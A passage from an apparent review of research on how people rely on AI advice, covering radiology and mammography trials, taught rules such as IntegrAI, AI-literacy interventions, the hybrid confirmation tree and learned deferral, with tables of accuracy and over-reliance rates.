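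Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) report a more hopeful result in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*. They gave 101 US radiologists 20 cases, each with a short description and at least one image. One group worked alone. The others saw advice from GPT-4 in one of three formats: a single diagnosis with little or no explanation, a list of five possible diagnoses with a short reason for each, or a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning.

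| Format | GPT-4's top diagnosis was right | Radiologists' gain over working alone, in percentage points | Radiologists followed a wrong diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single diagnosis | 75% | 5.0 | 30.6% |
| List of five | 65% | 2.5 | 80.0% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 80% | 12.2 | 30.4% |

The last column covers cases in which GPT-4's diagnosis and explanation were both wrong. Of the three gains, only the one for step-by-step reasoning was statistically significant.

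Spitzer and colleagues conclude that the model's reasoning helps radiologists find and correct its errors. The last column supports this poorly, because radiologists followed wrong diagnoses just as often with the reasoning as with a single diagnosis. GPT-4 was also right slightly more often when it reasoned step by step, so the radiologists who saw its reasoning had better advice to follow. When the researchers kept only the cases on which GPT-4 did equally well in every format, they found no significant benefit from the reasoning, though this excluded many of the cases where the advice could have mattered most. Another analysis, which adjusted for whether GPT-4 was right, still favoured the reasoning.

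The step-by-step reasoning may therefore help, but mainly by persuading radiologists to accept correct diagnoses, even when the reasoning is faulty. Radiologists followed a correct diagnosis with wrong step-by-step reasoning 94.0% of the time, compared with 81.2% for a correct single diagnosis with a wrong brief explanation. They can't have been using the reasoning as a reliable test of the diagnosis.

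Radiologists did worst when GPT-4 gave them a list of five diagnoses. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that such a list looks complete, so radiologists stop considering other diagnoses. That is plausible, but GPT-4's top diagnosis was wrong on only seven of the 20 cases in this format, and on five and four in the others, so a couple of especially convincing errors could account for much of the difference.

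The other two groups rejected about 70% of wrong diagnoses, which is still far better than the radiologists did in the mammography experiment. This may be partly because Spitzer's radiologists typed their own diagnosis, while Dratsch's picked from a short scale, where they could easily match the AI's answer by accident. A radiologist who rejected GPT-4's diagnosis may also have replaced it with another wrong one.

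An explanation describes how the AI reached its answer. To decide when to override that answer, a user needs a sign that differs between right and wrong answers. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* cites earlier studies in which people got better at telling right advice from wrong after seeing information such as how likely the advice was to be correct. In an article by the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA), Dratsch also suggests showing the probability of each output.

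A confidence score that only repeats the AI's average accuracy won't help people spot wrong answers, so the score has to be lower on those answers. This may be hard to achieve with chatbots, since language models tend not to express uncertainty even when they lack the relevant knowledge, as Marcoccia and colleagues note.

### When people ignore good advice

In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) describe a randomized trial in which 50 doctors worked through difficult written cases. *Augmentation or erosion?* reports a median score of 76% for the doctors who could use GPT-4 and 74% for those with only conventional resources. GPT-4 alone scored 92%, so the doctors who used it should have done much better if they had simply believed whatever it told them. Goh and colleagues suggest that the doctors may have written poor prompts, stuck to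 their first impressions, or dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted them, but did not test these explanations.

The used-car buyers also ignored good advice. They overrode right advice in 20.8% of all their decisions and wrong advice in 9.7%, so about 68% of their overrides were mistakes, compared with the 75% expected if they had overridden the AI at random. They could tell right advice from wrong slightly better than chance, but not nearly well enough to justify overriding it as often as they did.

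Tao, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, looked for signs that specialists in two Chinese hospitals were copying from a chatbot's reports. About two thirds of the trial's 2,069 patients talked to the chatbot before they saw a specialist. The chatbot wrote the specialist a report with the patient's history, preliminary diagnoses and suggested tests. If the 111 specialists had been copying from these reports, their notes on those patients should have differed from their notes on the rest, but a statistical classifier did no better than chance at telling the two sets apart.

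This study is useful evidence from busy clinics, but a weak test of whether doctors catch errors. The specialists read the report on the patient's phone, an arrangement the researchers chose to prevent direct copying, and spent an average of 15 seconds on it. The researchers didn't plant any errors. A specialist who accepted a correct diagnosis without thinking could also write the same note as one who had worked it out.

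The strongest reason for optimism is the MASAI trial of about 106,000 women in Sweden's breast screening program, which *Augmentation or erosion?* also covers. Radiologists with AI support found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under the standard system, in which two radiologists read each scan. Specificity was 98.5% in both groups, so the extra detections didn't come with a higher rate of false alarms. The trial didn't measure how often radiologists caught the AI's mistakes. They may have missed many of them and still done better than radiologists without AI, if the AI was right often enough.

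*Augmentation or erosion?* suggests a reason AI helped in screening but not in Goh's trial. A mark on a mammogram shows the radiologist where to look, so she can check it quickly, whereas checking a diagnosis takes much the same reasoning as reaching it. The idea is untested, but it would be easy to apply to the contract. If the summary gave a clause number for every point, the office worker could check each one in seconds, though she still wouldn't see what was missing.

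The same habit of weighing advice against one's own view may explain why some people accept wrong answers about films and others dismiss right diagnoses. Marcoccia and colleagues point out that people usually give advice too little weight, moving only about a third of the way towards an adviser's view. But they can only do this if they have a view to start from. Most participants in the film quiz probably had none, so they had nothing to weigh the AI's answer against. A doctor with a first impression, or a car buyer with a hunch about the price, has a view to defend. The mammography results fit this less well, since a radiologist can form her own view of an image. If this explanation is broadly right, a chart that made everyone more sceptical of AI would help the people guessing about films but make Goh's doctors perform worse.

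## Experiments that taught people explicit rules

Making people warier of AI in general leads them to reject good advice as well as bad. Teaching them where a particular AI fails could avoid this, because they would need to be wary only in those cases. Several groups of researchers have tried this and measured whether people then made better decisions.

### How IntegrAI writes a rule

*Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding* (Mozannar, Lee and colleagues, 2023) introduced IntegrAI, a program that writes rules for when to use an AI's answer and when to ignore it. IntegrAI bases its rules on records of what people and the AI got right, whereas published charts are mostly based on opinion. In the main test, people had to say whether a blurred photograph taken from a car showed a traffic light, and an image-recognition model gave its own answer.

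The program first needs data on what people do without rules. Twenty-five people judged images alone and then with the AI's help, and the researchers recorded each time someone pressed a button to use the AI's answer. They used the resulting 400 examples to estimate what people would do with the rest of the images.

IntegrAI then places similar images close together and searches for clusters where a single instruction, "use" or "ignore", would prevent the most mistakes caused by people's habits. A cluster's score is the number of errors people would make by following their habits minus the number they would make by following the instruction. For any one image, the best choice is to use the AI if it is right and the person is wrong, and otherwise to ignore it. The researchers can require most images in a cluster to have the same best choice, and they can also limit the cluster's size.

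Next, a language model describes each cluster in words, using captions of 15 images inside it and five outside. The program tests the description by finding an outside image that fits it well and an inside image that fits it badly, then prompts the language model to revise it. In one example, the first description covered highways at night but left out that the roads were nearly empty, because captions mention cars only when cars are present. After two rounds, the description specified an "uncongested highway".

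Finally, people take a short lesson on each cluster. They judge one image while seeing the AI's answer, then find out whether they and the AI were right. Next, they read the description, the instruction, and the accuracy rates of people and the AI on such images. They can also browse more examples. At the end, they repeat any lesson they got wrong.

### Traffic lights and exam questions

Mozannar and colleagues tested the lessons on new participants. The traffic-light experiment had 50 people in each condition. Another experiment used multiple-choice exam questions, and GPT-3.5 gave an answer and a one-sentence explanation for each. In some conditions, IntegrAI's instruction appeared next to each item while people answered.

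| Condition | Traffic lights: correct | Exam questions: correct |
|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 79.0% | 72.9% |
| People alone | 78.5% | 52.8% |
| People with AI, no lessons | 77.2% | 75.0% |
| People with AI, after lessons | 82.6% | 74.4% |
| People with AI, instruction shown on each item | 81.4% | 69.8% |
| People with AI, lessons and instructions | 79.9% | 73.7% |
| People with AI, practice and feedback but no rules | 80.4% | not tested |

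On the traffic-light task, people who took the lessons got about one more image right in every 20 than people who didn't (p = 0.042 after correction for multiple comparisons). They also did better than either the AI alone or people alone, which is the standard Guo and colleagues proposed. They used the AI's answer more often than the untaught group (25.5% of the time against 16.5%), so the lessons didn't work by making people suspicious of the AI.

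It is less clear that the rules themselves caused the improvement. People who practised with feedback but never saw a rule scored 80.4%, only 2.2 points below the taught group, and that difference could easily be due to chance. Mozannar and colleagues suggest that the taught group gained something beyond familiarity with the task, and point out that the practice group did not do significantly better than the untaught group.

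The wording of the rules is another reason for doubt. One description covers "city streets and highways with varying weather conditions, traffic, and signage", which fits most photographs taken from a car. Several mention traffic lights, so people would have to answer the question before they knew whether the rule applied. They may have learned more from the example images than from the words. If so, a printed chart, which has only the words, would lose much of the benefit.

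The exam questions are closer to what people ask chatbots, and the lessons made no difference on them. When questions came with an instruction, accuracy was five points lower and people took about six seconds longer on each. This is weak evidence of harm (corrected p = 0.101), but there is no sign that the instructions helped.

Mozannar and colleagues offer two possible reasons. GPT-3.5 scored 20 points higher than people on these questions, so people had little to add, and its explanations sometimes included statements that it couldn't answer, which already warned people. A third possible reason is that the "untaught" group had also seen something like a rule. Everyone read a card about the AI before starting, and the card for the exam questions listed GPT-3.5's accuracy by subject, from 42% on global facts to 86% on psychology and sociology. The experiment therefore compared lessons plus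 the list with the list alone, so it can't show whether the list was useful.

Even perfect use of the rules would have raised scores only slightly. GPT-3.5 was right 42% to 44% of the time in its three worst subjects, and the card listed people's average as 50%. If people also got half the questions right in those three subjects, ignoring GPT-3.5 there would have raised their scores in those subjects by about seven points. Because there were 14 subjects, the overall gain would have been about 1.5 points, which is smaller than the standard error of each group's score. Mozannar and colleagues do not report a separate group size for this test, and each person answered only 15 questions per condition.

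The rules also describe models that few people would use now. The card's figure of 60% for elementary mathematics is as out of date as the Canadian list's entry on arithmetic. IntegrAI can produce rules for a new model, but someone has to collect new data and teach everyone the new rules.

### Whether there was anything to teach

Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right*, investigated why the lessons on exam questions had failed. They first checked whether language models' mistakes fall into classes worth teaching, which they defined as classes of questions that a model got wrong at least a third of the time. They calculated the share of all the model's errors that fell in these classes, which is the sensitivity of a rule that flags every question in them.

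In a set of 4,900 school mathematics problems sorted by required skill, five skills qualified for GPT-3.5 and covered 37.6% of its errors. Only one skill qualified for the stronger GPT-4o, and it covered 11.2% of that model's errors. (The analysis excluded one skill with 0% accuracy as an outlier.) Someone who followed the single GPT-4o rule perfectly would still miss nearly nine errors in ten, although Stringham and colleagues see a benefit in having only one rule to remember. A lower threshold would catch more errors but cause more false alarms.

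IntegrAI also described known failure classes poorly. On a scale from 1 (no match) to 5 (perfect match), its descriptions never averaged above 3.25. Giving a language model all the wrong answers and asking what they had in common worked better in most cases, with a best score of 4.47. The people in the exam experiment may therefore have learned slightly wrong rules.

Stringham and colleagues then taught 20 people the original descriptions. Before and after the lesson, participants said whether they would use the AI for each of the same 20 questions. Eighteen of the 20 participants got better at anticipating when GPT-3.5 would fail. This is encouraging, but the evidence is limited because there was no untaught group for comparison, everyone saw the questions twice, and the participants were doctoral students in language technology and their friends.

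The lesson also made people worse at some subjects.

| Subject | Failures anticipated correctly before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Global facts | 13% | 87% |
| Elementary mathematics | 60% | 92% |
| High school statistics | 50% | 31% |
| Machine learning | 50% | 8% |
| Moral scenarios | 64% | 12% |

Machine learning and moral scenarios were two of GPT-3.5's worst subjects, and people seem to have matched these questions to descriptions that didn't clearly apply. An incomplete list can do harm because, when an entry is missing, people stretch a similar one to fit instead of treating the case as "unknown". A public servant who classes a question about leaving a contract as "summarising" makes the same kind of mistake.

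Stringham and colleagues argue that researchers should measure whether people can anticipate an AI's failures, not only whether they get more answers right. Someone can correctly decide not to use the AI and still answer wrongly because they don't know the answer either. That is a fair point about a quiz, where people who distrust the AI can only guess. At work, someone who distrusts a summary can read the contract or ask a colleague. An employer would still need to know whether the final answers improved, since anticipating failures is useful only if people then do something better.

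### Which failures people can learn

IntegrAI grew out of an experiment in which people wrote the rules themselves. Mozannar, Satyanarayan and Sontag (2021), in *Teaching Humans When To Defer to a Classifier via Exemplars*, assumed that people judge a new case by recalling similar ones. Their program therefore chose a few examples that would best show where the AI was strong and weak. It also showed features of the cases around each example, so that participants could see how widely the lesson applied. After each example, participants wrote down when they would trust the AI.

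Participants answered questions about written passages. The researchers used a simulated AI, so they knew exactly where it failed. Only about half of the participants described its failures accurately, and they performed better than the rest. This doesn't prove that the description helped them, because a careful reader is more likely both to spot the pattern and to answer correctly.

In *Beyond Accuracy* (2019), Bansal and colleagues had people work with a simulated AI whose mistakes depended on visible features of each item. People more easily learned when to override the AI if a few features were enough to describe when it failed, and if it failed consistently when those features were present. In Dreyfuss and Raux's experiment, colour met only the first condition, because it predicted when people would fail but not when the AI would.

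Current models can make consistent mistakes that are too complicated for a short rule to cover. On *Humanity's First Exam*, for example, a model could fail one question every time and still pass near-copies of it.

Cabrera and colleagues (2023) showed people short descriptions of how an AI performed on particular kinds of case, so they didn't have to discover the patterns themselves. The descriptions could improve accuracy, both by exposing the AI's failures and by encouraging people to use it where it was better than they were. Mozannar and colleagues note that the AI and the descriptions were simulated. This removes the hardest part of the job, which in real use is finding out what the AI gets wrong.

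People who know the subject can also write the rules. Lai and colleagues (2022) tried this with content moderation and called it conditional delegation. People decided in advance which kinds of post an AI could handle alone, and the system applied their rules, so nobody had to remember a rule while working.

### Lessons and warnings about AI in general

Most workplace training covers AI in general, like the prompting overview that failed to protect the consultants in Dell'Acqua and colleagues' study. Three recent experiments with language models measured how such teaching or similar warnings affect over-reliance and under-reliance separately.

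In *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations*, Puppart and Aru (2025) randomly assigned 36 Estonian students in their last year of school to read one of two texts. One text only introduced ChatGPT, while the other, which students spent about four minutes on, also explained how it works, where it goes wrong and how to use it wisely. Both groups then solved eight mathematics puzzles with answers that ChatGPT had actually given, half of which were wrong.

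Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Students to Question the Machine*, studied a two-hour workshop for French pupils aged 13 to 15. The pupils practised predicting whether a prompt would get a good answer, trying it, judging the result and revising the prompt. Two days later they worked on science problems with a chatbot and could accept or replace suggested prompts, half of which left out information the chatbot needed.

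*To Rely or Not to Rely?* (Bo, Wan and Anderson, 2024) tested changes to the advice instead of teaching people. In the randomized experiment, 400 people answered questions alone and then again after seeing advice from GPT-4o. Some saw a reminder to verify the advice, others saw uncertain words highlighted, and others saw an argument for an answer but had to work out which answer it supported.

In the table's workshop results, over-reliance means accepting a poor prompt, and under-reliance means rejecting a good one. An asterisk marks a statistically significant change.

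| What people received | Over-reliance, without and with it | Under-reliance, without and with it |
|---|---|---|
| Short text (mathematics puzzles) | 55.9%, 48.7% | 19.1%, 36.8%* |
| Workshop (suggested prompts) | 66.7%, 51.5%* | 20.8%, 25.6% |
| Reminder to verify (logic questions) | 56%, 44% | 34%, 29% |
| Highlighted words (logic questions) | 56%, 38%* | 34%, 48% |
| Answer left implicit (logic questions) | 56%, 37%* | 34%, 42% |

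The short text did more harm than good. Over eight puzzles, students who read it rejected an average of 0.3 more wrong answers and 0.7 more right ones than students who didn't. The sample was too small to rule out a real fall in over-reliance, but the fall would have to be much larger than the one Puppart and Aru measured to make up for the lost right answers. Rejecting a wrong answer didn't help much. Across both groups, students rejected 69 wrong answers and then found the right one 22 times, only slightly more often than if they had picked one of the four remaining options at random.

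The workshop had a better result, perhaps because pupils practised judging answers instead of just reading about mistakes. Pupils who attended were also more than twice as likely as those who didn't to ask a follow-up question after accepting a poor prompt (59.2% against 27.9%), and they scored higher on the problems (11.4 out of 20 against 10.3). However, Clerc and colleagues found no significant improvement in how well pupils told good prompts from poor ones. Attendance depended on school timetables rather than random assignment, so the groups may have differed from the start. Accepting a suggested prompt is also a different decision from accepting an answer.

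In Bo and colleagues' experiment, the simplest warning, a reminder, was the only one of the three changes that significantly improved the balance between accepting right and wrong advice. It did so only on the logic questions, not when people estimated the number of beans in a jar. None of the changes significantly improved final accuracy on either task. Bo and colleagues warn that people may stop noticing a reminder they see every day.

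Leaving the answer implicit is the closest any of these experiments came to a forced pause, because people had to work before they could use the advice. On the bean question, this cut over-reliance from 85% to 57% but raised under-reliance from 9% to 33%, if any movement towards GPT-4o's estimate counts as reliance. People also took much longer. Some may have decided that finishing the sum was not worth the trouble and rejected the advice regardless of its quality.

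Puppart and Aru saw a similar pattern in how long their students took. Students who spent longer on puzzles with wrong advice tended to reject more of it, but the same was true of right advice. These are correlations in a small group, and hard puzzles may take longer to think about. Still, they give no reason to expect that making people wait would help them tell good advice from bad.

Warnings have worked better in some earlier experiments. Puppart and Aru cite two. In Chiang and Yin (2021), a short text about an AI's weaker performance on unfamiliar data reduced over-reliance. In Morrill and Noetel (2023), a five-minute lesson reduced both over-reliance and under-reliance. Both experiments used simulated AI systems, not chatbots. Chiang and Yin's warning was also more specific than most, since it identified a condition under which the AI would do worse.

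None of these experiments tested a flowchart or checklist like those that universities and governments publish. The reminder to verify is the closest in content, but people saw it beside each answer, so they didn't have to remember to consult a chart.

### When the whole problem is known

Short written procedures can improve decisions in other settings. In *Boosting human decision-making with AI-generated decision aids*, Becker, Skirzyński and colleagues (2022) used software to write instructions for planning a road trip and choosing a mortgage. In the road trip task, people had to find a cheap route to a city with an airport, and looking up the price of a night in each city was costly. In the mortgage task, they could look up interest rates over different periods before choosing. People who had the instructions did significantly better at both tasks.

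The software can find a good procedure because the researchers give it a complete description of the problem, including the choices, the cost of each piece of information and how much the outcomes are likely to vary. It calculates which piece of information to look up next and when to stop, then turns the result into written steps. For example, when distant outcomes vary most, it makes sense to look at those first, but people often concentrate on the near ones.

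Becker and colleagues found that people understood step-by-step instructions more easily than the flowchart produced by an earlier version of the software. People used that flowchart to check each step they were considering, and it gave a yes or no answer. Tiulkanov's flowchart resembles it, because the worker already has a use in mind and only checks whether it is acceptable. An instruction such as "Find the notice period in the contract, then compare it with the summary" would be closer to the step-by-step instructions that worked.

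But better wording can't supply missing facts. The mortgage instructions didn't have to predict whether a displayed interest rate was false. To describe the contract task as completely, someone would need to know how often the chatbot gets each kind of clause wrong and how often the worker would notice the error.

### What separates the successes from the failures

No single experiment has varied all the likely causes, so the evidence comes from comparing studies that differ in many ways. Rules seem to help most when people can tell from the task itself which class it belongs to. Stringham and colleagues' participants got better at anticipating the AI's failures on elementary mathematics questions, which they could identify at a glance, but worse on questions that no description clearly fitted.

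People also need a better option when they follow a rule to ignore the AI. In the traffic light experiment, people and the AI were about equally accurate, so choosing well between them could produce a better result than either alone. In the exam experiment and the mathematics puzzles, people who rejected the AI's answer often had no better one. Better options will be harder to find as AI improves, unless the rule is to check a source rather than rely on one's own judgement.

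Specific information about failures is more likely than a general warning to help people tell correct AI answers from incorrect ones, because it gives them a reason to treat two answers differently. Practice may matter as much. The traffic light lessons and the school workshop both had people judge examples, while the short text only told students about mistakes. Published charts usually don't include practice.

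A fixed list of clauses to look up in the contract could meet these conditions. If an audit showed that the chatbot often got indemnities wrong, a contracts department could add them to the list and train staff on a few faulty summaries. Staff would know when the rule applied, and they could rely on the contract, which is more reliable than the summary.

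## Rules built into the workflow

A list of clauses to look up helps only if staff remember it and use it before the summary has convinced them. An organisation can rely less on their memory and judgement by building the rule into the workflow. It might have a person answer before seeing the AI's answer, send the riskiest cases to a second person, or use software to predict which tasks the AI will get wrong.

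### Two separate answers and a tiebreaker

*Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) tested a rule called the hybrid confirmation tree. A person and an AI answer the same question separately. If they agree, their answer stands. If they disagree, a second person, who also hasn't seen the AI's answer, breaks the tie. Nobody has to judge whether the AI is trustworthy, and the rule needs no data on past errors.

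Let p_H be the chance that a person is right and p_AI the chance that the AI is right. Assume that both people are equally good and that everyone's mistakes are independent. The final answer is right if the first person and the AI are both right, or if only one of them is right and the second person sides with that one. The chance of this is

p_H × p_AI + p_H² × (1 − p_AI) + (1 − p_H) × p_AI × p_H.

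If people are right 75% of the time and the AI 80%, the three terms are 0.60, 0.1125 and 0.15, so the tree is right 86.25% of the time. On yes-or-no questions, a majority vote between two people and the AI gives the same result, but with the tree the second person has to answer only when the first person and the AI disagree, which here is 35% of the time.

The advantage disappears if the AI is much better than the people. If each person is right 75% of the time, the tree beats the AI alone only while the AI is right less than 90% of the time. If the AI is right 95% of the time, the tree is right only 91.9% of the time, because two people can outvote a correct AI. Each person would have to be right more than 81% of the time for the tree to beat that AI.

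Berger and colleagues took ten existing sets of yes-or-no judgements, made with and without AI advice, and calculated what the tree would have produced for every possible pair of people. They didn't run the tree with real teams. The data cover 41,809 judgements by 1,229 people on questions such as whether a skin lesion was cancerous, a video was a deepfake, a hotel review was fake or an offender would be rearrested. In all ten sets, the tree was more accurate than showing people the AI's advice. The overall gain was 4.45 percentage points (interval 3.7 to 5.3), ranging from almost nothing for beer reviews to more than six points for hotel reviews.

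### Why advice did worse

The two methods differ only when the first person and the AI disagree. When the AI was right, people who saw its advice adopted it 34% of the time, while the tiebreaker sided with the AI 71% of the time. When the AI was wrong, people who saw its advice kept their own correct answer 80% of the time, while the tiebreaker rejected the AI's answer 47% of the time.

In about 21 of every 100 cases, the AI was right and the person was wrong. The tree got about 15 of these right, compared with seven for people with advice. In about another 13 cases, the AI was wrong and the person was right. The tree got six of these right, compared with ten for people with advice. So the tree gained about eight right answers in the first group and lost about four in the second.

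Berger and colleagues explain people's use of advice with signal detection theory, which gives a number for discrimination and another for response bias. The first step is to convert the rates at which people adopt right and wrong advice into z-scores (the number of standard deviations above or below the middle of a bell curve). Discrimination, written d′, is the difference between the two scores:

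d′ = z(right advice adopted) − z(wrong advice adopted).

Response bias, written c, is their average with the sign reversed:

c = −½ × [z(right advice adopted) + z(wrong advice adopted)].

A d′ of zero means people adopt wrong advice as often as right advice. A positive c means they are reluctant to change their minds, whatever the quality of the advice. The overall adoption rates of 34% for right advice and 20% for wrong advice give a d′ of about 0.43 and a c of about 0.63. People were slightly able to tell right advice from wrong, but they were mostly reluctant to change their minds.

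In the example above, people who used advice this way would be right 78.8% of the time, slightly less often than if they always followed the AI. If a chart removed their reluctance without improving their discrimination, they would be right 80.5% of the time. To match the tree's 86.25%, they would need a d′ of about 1.35, three times their current level. A chart that made them warier would raise c and lower their accuracy further.

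This comparison overstates the tree's accuracy because it assumes that the AI and the tiebreaker make mistakes independently. In the data, the tiebreaker was right far less often when the AI was wrong (47%) than when the AI was right (71%), presumably because many cases that mislead an AI also mislead people. With those rates, the tree in the example would be right about 81% of the time, which is still better than advice but barely better than the AI alone.

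The signal detection model correctly predicted whether the tree or advice would do better in 37 of 41 comparisons. This is weaker evidence for the model than it sounds, because Berger and colleagues gave it the adoption rates they had measured in the same data. The model is more useful for working out what would have to change. For example, people judging hotel reviews were right 51% of the time alone, while the AI was right 87% of the time. They needed to take the AI's advice more often, and getting better at telling good advice from bad mattered less.

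The tree failed on the hotel reviews. It did about six points worse than showing people the AI's verdict together with its accuracy, because the tiebreaker was about as accurate as guessing. Berger and colleagues also compared the tree with 16 versions of AI support that included explanations or similar information, and the tree did better than 11 of them. But in three of those 11, people saw only an explanation or similar examples, without the AI's verdict, so they had no advice to follow.

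### What the tree costs

The second person had to step in for 20% of cases in one colonoscopy dataset and 49% in the hotel reviews. The first person also has to do every task in full, so the tree can't save the office worker any time on her forty-page contract, but it can prevent mistakes, including her own.

Suppose she gets 95% of her own summaries right, the chatbot gets 90% right, and comparing the two takes no time. If they disagree, a colleague needs another hour to settle the disagreement. The expected time lost, in minutes, depends on how much time a wrong cancellation notice wastes.

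| Option | A wrong notice wastes 10 hours | A wrong notice wastes 100 hours |
|---|---|---|
| By hand | 90 | 360 |
| AI, checked (d = 60%) | 49 | 282 |
| Hybrid confirmation tree | 81 | 145 |

For an ordinary contract, checking the chatbot's summary takes much less time. The tree is the best of the three when a wrong notice wastes more than about 27 hours. Correlated mistakes would raise that figure.

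Whether the tree beats advice depends on who breaks ties. Berger and colleagues divided people into low, middle and high performers. With a high performer as tiebreaker, the tree beat advice by 17 points for low performers and 5.6 points for high performers. With a low performer as tiebreaker, it did one to three points worse than advice. A contracts department should therefore have its most experienced people break ties, which is practical because they would see only the disputed cases.

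The tree also stops fewer of the AI's mistakes than people with advice do. It was 11.9 points less accurate than they were when the AI was wrong, and 10.4 points more accurate when the AI was right. Because the AI was right 77% of the time, the tree was more accurate overall. That makes it the better choice if all mistakes do the same harm, but not if the AI's mistakes tend to be much worse than people's.

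It isn't clear how well these results would apply in an office. The people whose answers served as tiebreakers didn't know they were breaking a tie. A tiebreaker in an office would know the case was disputed, and might take more care or side with a colleague out of loyalty. Nearly all the AI systems were classifiers, which sort cases into fixed categories. The only language model was ChatGPT 3.5, which judged whether news headlines were true and was right 52% of the time, counting "unsure" as wrong. The tree's gain on that task was three points, with an interval from −4 to +10.

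### Sending risky cases to a second reader

Breast cancer screening provides much better evidence, because hospitals have tried workflow rules on real patients. The MASAI trial compared AI support with Sweden's standard practice of having two readers for each mammogram. The software gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. According to *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*, one radiologist read the mammograms that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10.

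Radiologists with AI found more cancers with fewer readings. *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reports 44% fewer readings, an average of 1.15 per woman instead of 2.07.

Neither result measures how many cancers the radiologists missed. To estimate that, the researchers followed the women for two years and counted interval cancers, those diagnosed between screenings. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports 82 with AI and 93 without, and *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports rates of 1.55 and 1.76 per 1,000 women. That difference could easily be due to chance. But the trial's main purpose was to rule out an interval cancer rate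 more than 20% higher with AI, and it did, because the confidence interval runs from 35% lower to 18% higher.

Sensitivity, here the share of all known cancers that screening found, was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without. This difference probably overstates the benefit. Radiologists with AI found 76 more cancers, but interval cancers fell by only 11. Most of the other 65 or so might have turned up at the next screening, and some might never have caused trouble. Finding a cancer one round earlier may still save a life, but two years is too short to tell.

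MASAI is the strongest evidence so far that a simple rule for using AI can work. The researchers assigned women at random, measured what happened to them, and showed that the rule saved a great deal of work without a detectable increase in missed cancers. However, the trial doesn't show how much of this came from the routing. The software also marked suspicious areas on the images, as Lund University notes, and these marks may have helped radiologists find more cancers. At least one radiologist read every mammogram, so the rule never cleared one without a check.

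A rule such as "two readers for a score of 10" is simple only because the software does the sorting, and an update can change which women the rule picks out. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* compared two versions of such software on past examinations. The share of interval cancers given the top score of 10 stayed at about 45%, but the share of cancers found by screening that got this score rose from 87.1% with the older version to 93.5% with the newer one.

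A change of hospital can have a similar effect. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* reports that the cut-off for Google's mammography AI needed resetting when researchers ran it on live cases at 12 sites in England, because those cases differed from the earlier data. England has since begun a much larger trial, which is expected to involve nearly 700,000 women over three years, according to CNA's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026).

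### An alert after the first reading

PRAIM, a German study of 461,818 women at 12 screening sites, used a different rule (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025, *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*). Two radiologists read every mammogram. The software tagged the least suspicious examinations as "normal". For the most suspicious ones, the radiologist first read the images without help, and a "safety net" alert appeared only if she judged the examination unsuspicious. She could then change her mind or dismiss the alert.

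The safety net is similar to the tree in that the radiologist commits to a judgment before she learns what the AI found. Unlike in the tree, the same radiologist then settles any disagreement. Radiologists saw 2,233 alerts and accepted 1,077, slightly under half. The accepted alerts led to 204 cancer diagnoses, about an eighth of all the cancers found in the AI group. Radiologists who had already made up their minds therefore often changed them on disputed cases, at least when an alert was rare and pointed to a particular spot.

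Overall, radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.7 without, a rise of 17.6% (confidence interval 5.7% to 30.8%). They recalled slightly fewer women for further tests. This evidence is weaker than MASAI's because radiologists chose whether to use the AI for each examination. They were more likely to use it on examinations tagged as normal, and the researchers had to correct for this statistically. At least one of the researchers is affiliated with Vara, the company that makes the software.

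The "normal" tag could have made radiologists careless. They found cancer in 20 of 154,891 examinations with the tag when at least one radiologist used the AI, and in 25 of 107,164, nearly twice the rate, when neither did. The counts are small and the rates unadjusted, so the difference may not be meaningful, but it is in the direction we would expect from automation bias.

Eisemann and colleagues also calculated what would have happened if nobody had read the examinations tagged as normal, which were more than half of the total. The AI group's detection rate would still have been 16.7% higher than the control group's, and its recall rate would have been 15% lower. These figures are estimates from past data, since radiologists did read those images, and they can't include cancers that both the AI and the radiologists missed.

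*AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes a Swedish study, ScreenTrustCAD, in which two radiologists read each mammogram in live screening without seeing the AI's result. If the AI's score was above a set limit, the case went to a conference of radiologists even when neither reader had found anything. This procedure worked better than conventional reading. Like the tree, it treats disagreement as a reason to look again, but it sends disputed cases to a discussion instead of a vote.

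### Learning when to involve the AI

A fixed cut-off treats every radiologist alike. With learned deferral, a program uses past cases to learn whether the AI or a person is more likely to be right, then gives each new case to one of them. Google's CoDoC does this for medical images.

Noti and Chen (2022), in *Learning When to Advise Human Decision Makers*, tried a related idea with 1,096 people, who predicted whether criminal defendants would violate the terms of their pretrial release. Each participant first made a prediction alone. A program trained on 6,250 earlier predictions then decided whether to show them an algorithm's risk estimate. In 74.1% of cases, the program was right about whether the estimate would help. Always showing the estimate would have been right in 42% of cases.

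Participants who saw the estimate only in cases the program selected scored 0.781 on a measure of accuracy, where 1 is perfect. Those who always saw it scored 0.770, and those who never saw it scored 0.719. The algorithm alone scored 0.801. On a second measure, which penalises large errors less heavily, the first group did slightly better than the algorithm.

People also accepted 73.5% of the selected advice, compared with 30.5% when advice appeared every time. Better selection explains little of this difference, because people accepted 68.3% even when the program showed advice at random. People apparently pay more attention to advice when they don't get it every time. This is relevant to how often a reminder or warning should appear, though showing advice at random led to worse predictions overall than showing it every time.

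Selected advice improved accuracy, but it also led participants to miss more violations. They classed 51% of the defendants who broke their terms as low risk, up from 42% with constant advice, though they raised fewer false alarms about the other defendants. A court that worried mostly about missed violations might prefer constant advice, even though it was less accurate. Any learned rule has this problem if the people who train it don't first decide which mistakes matter most.

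### Asking the model whether it will succeed

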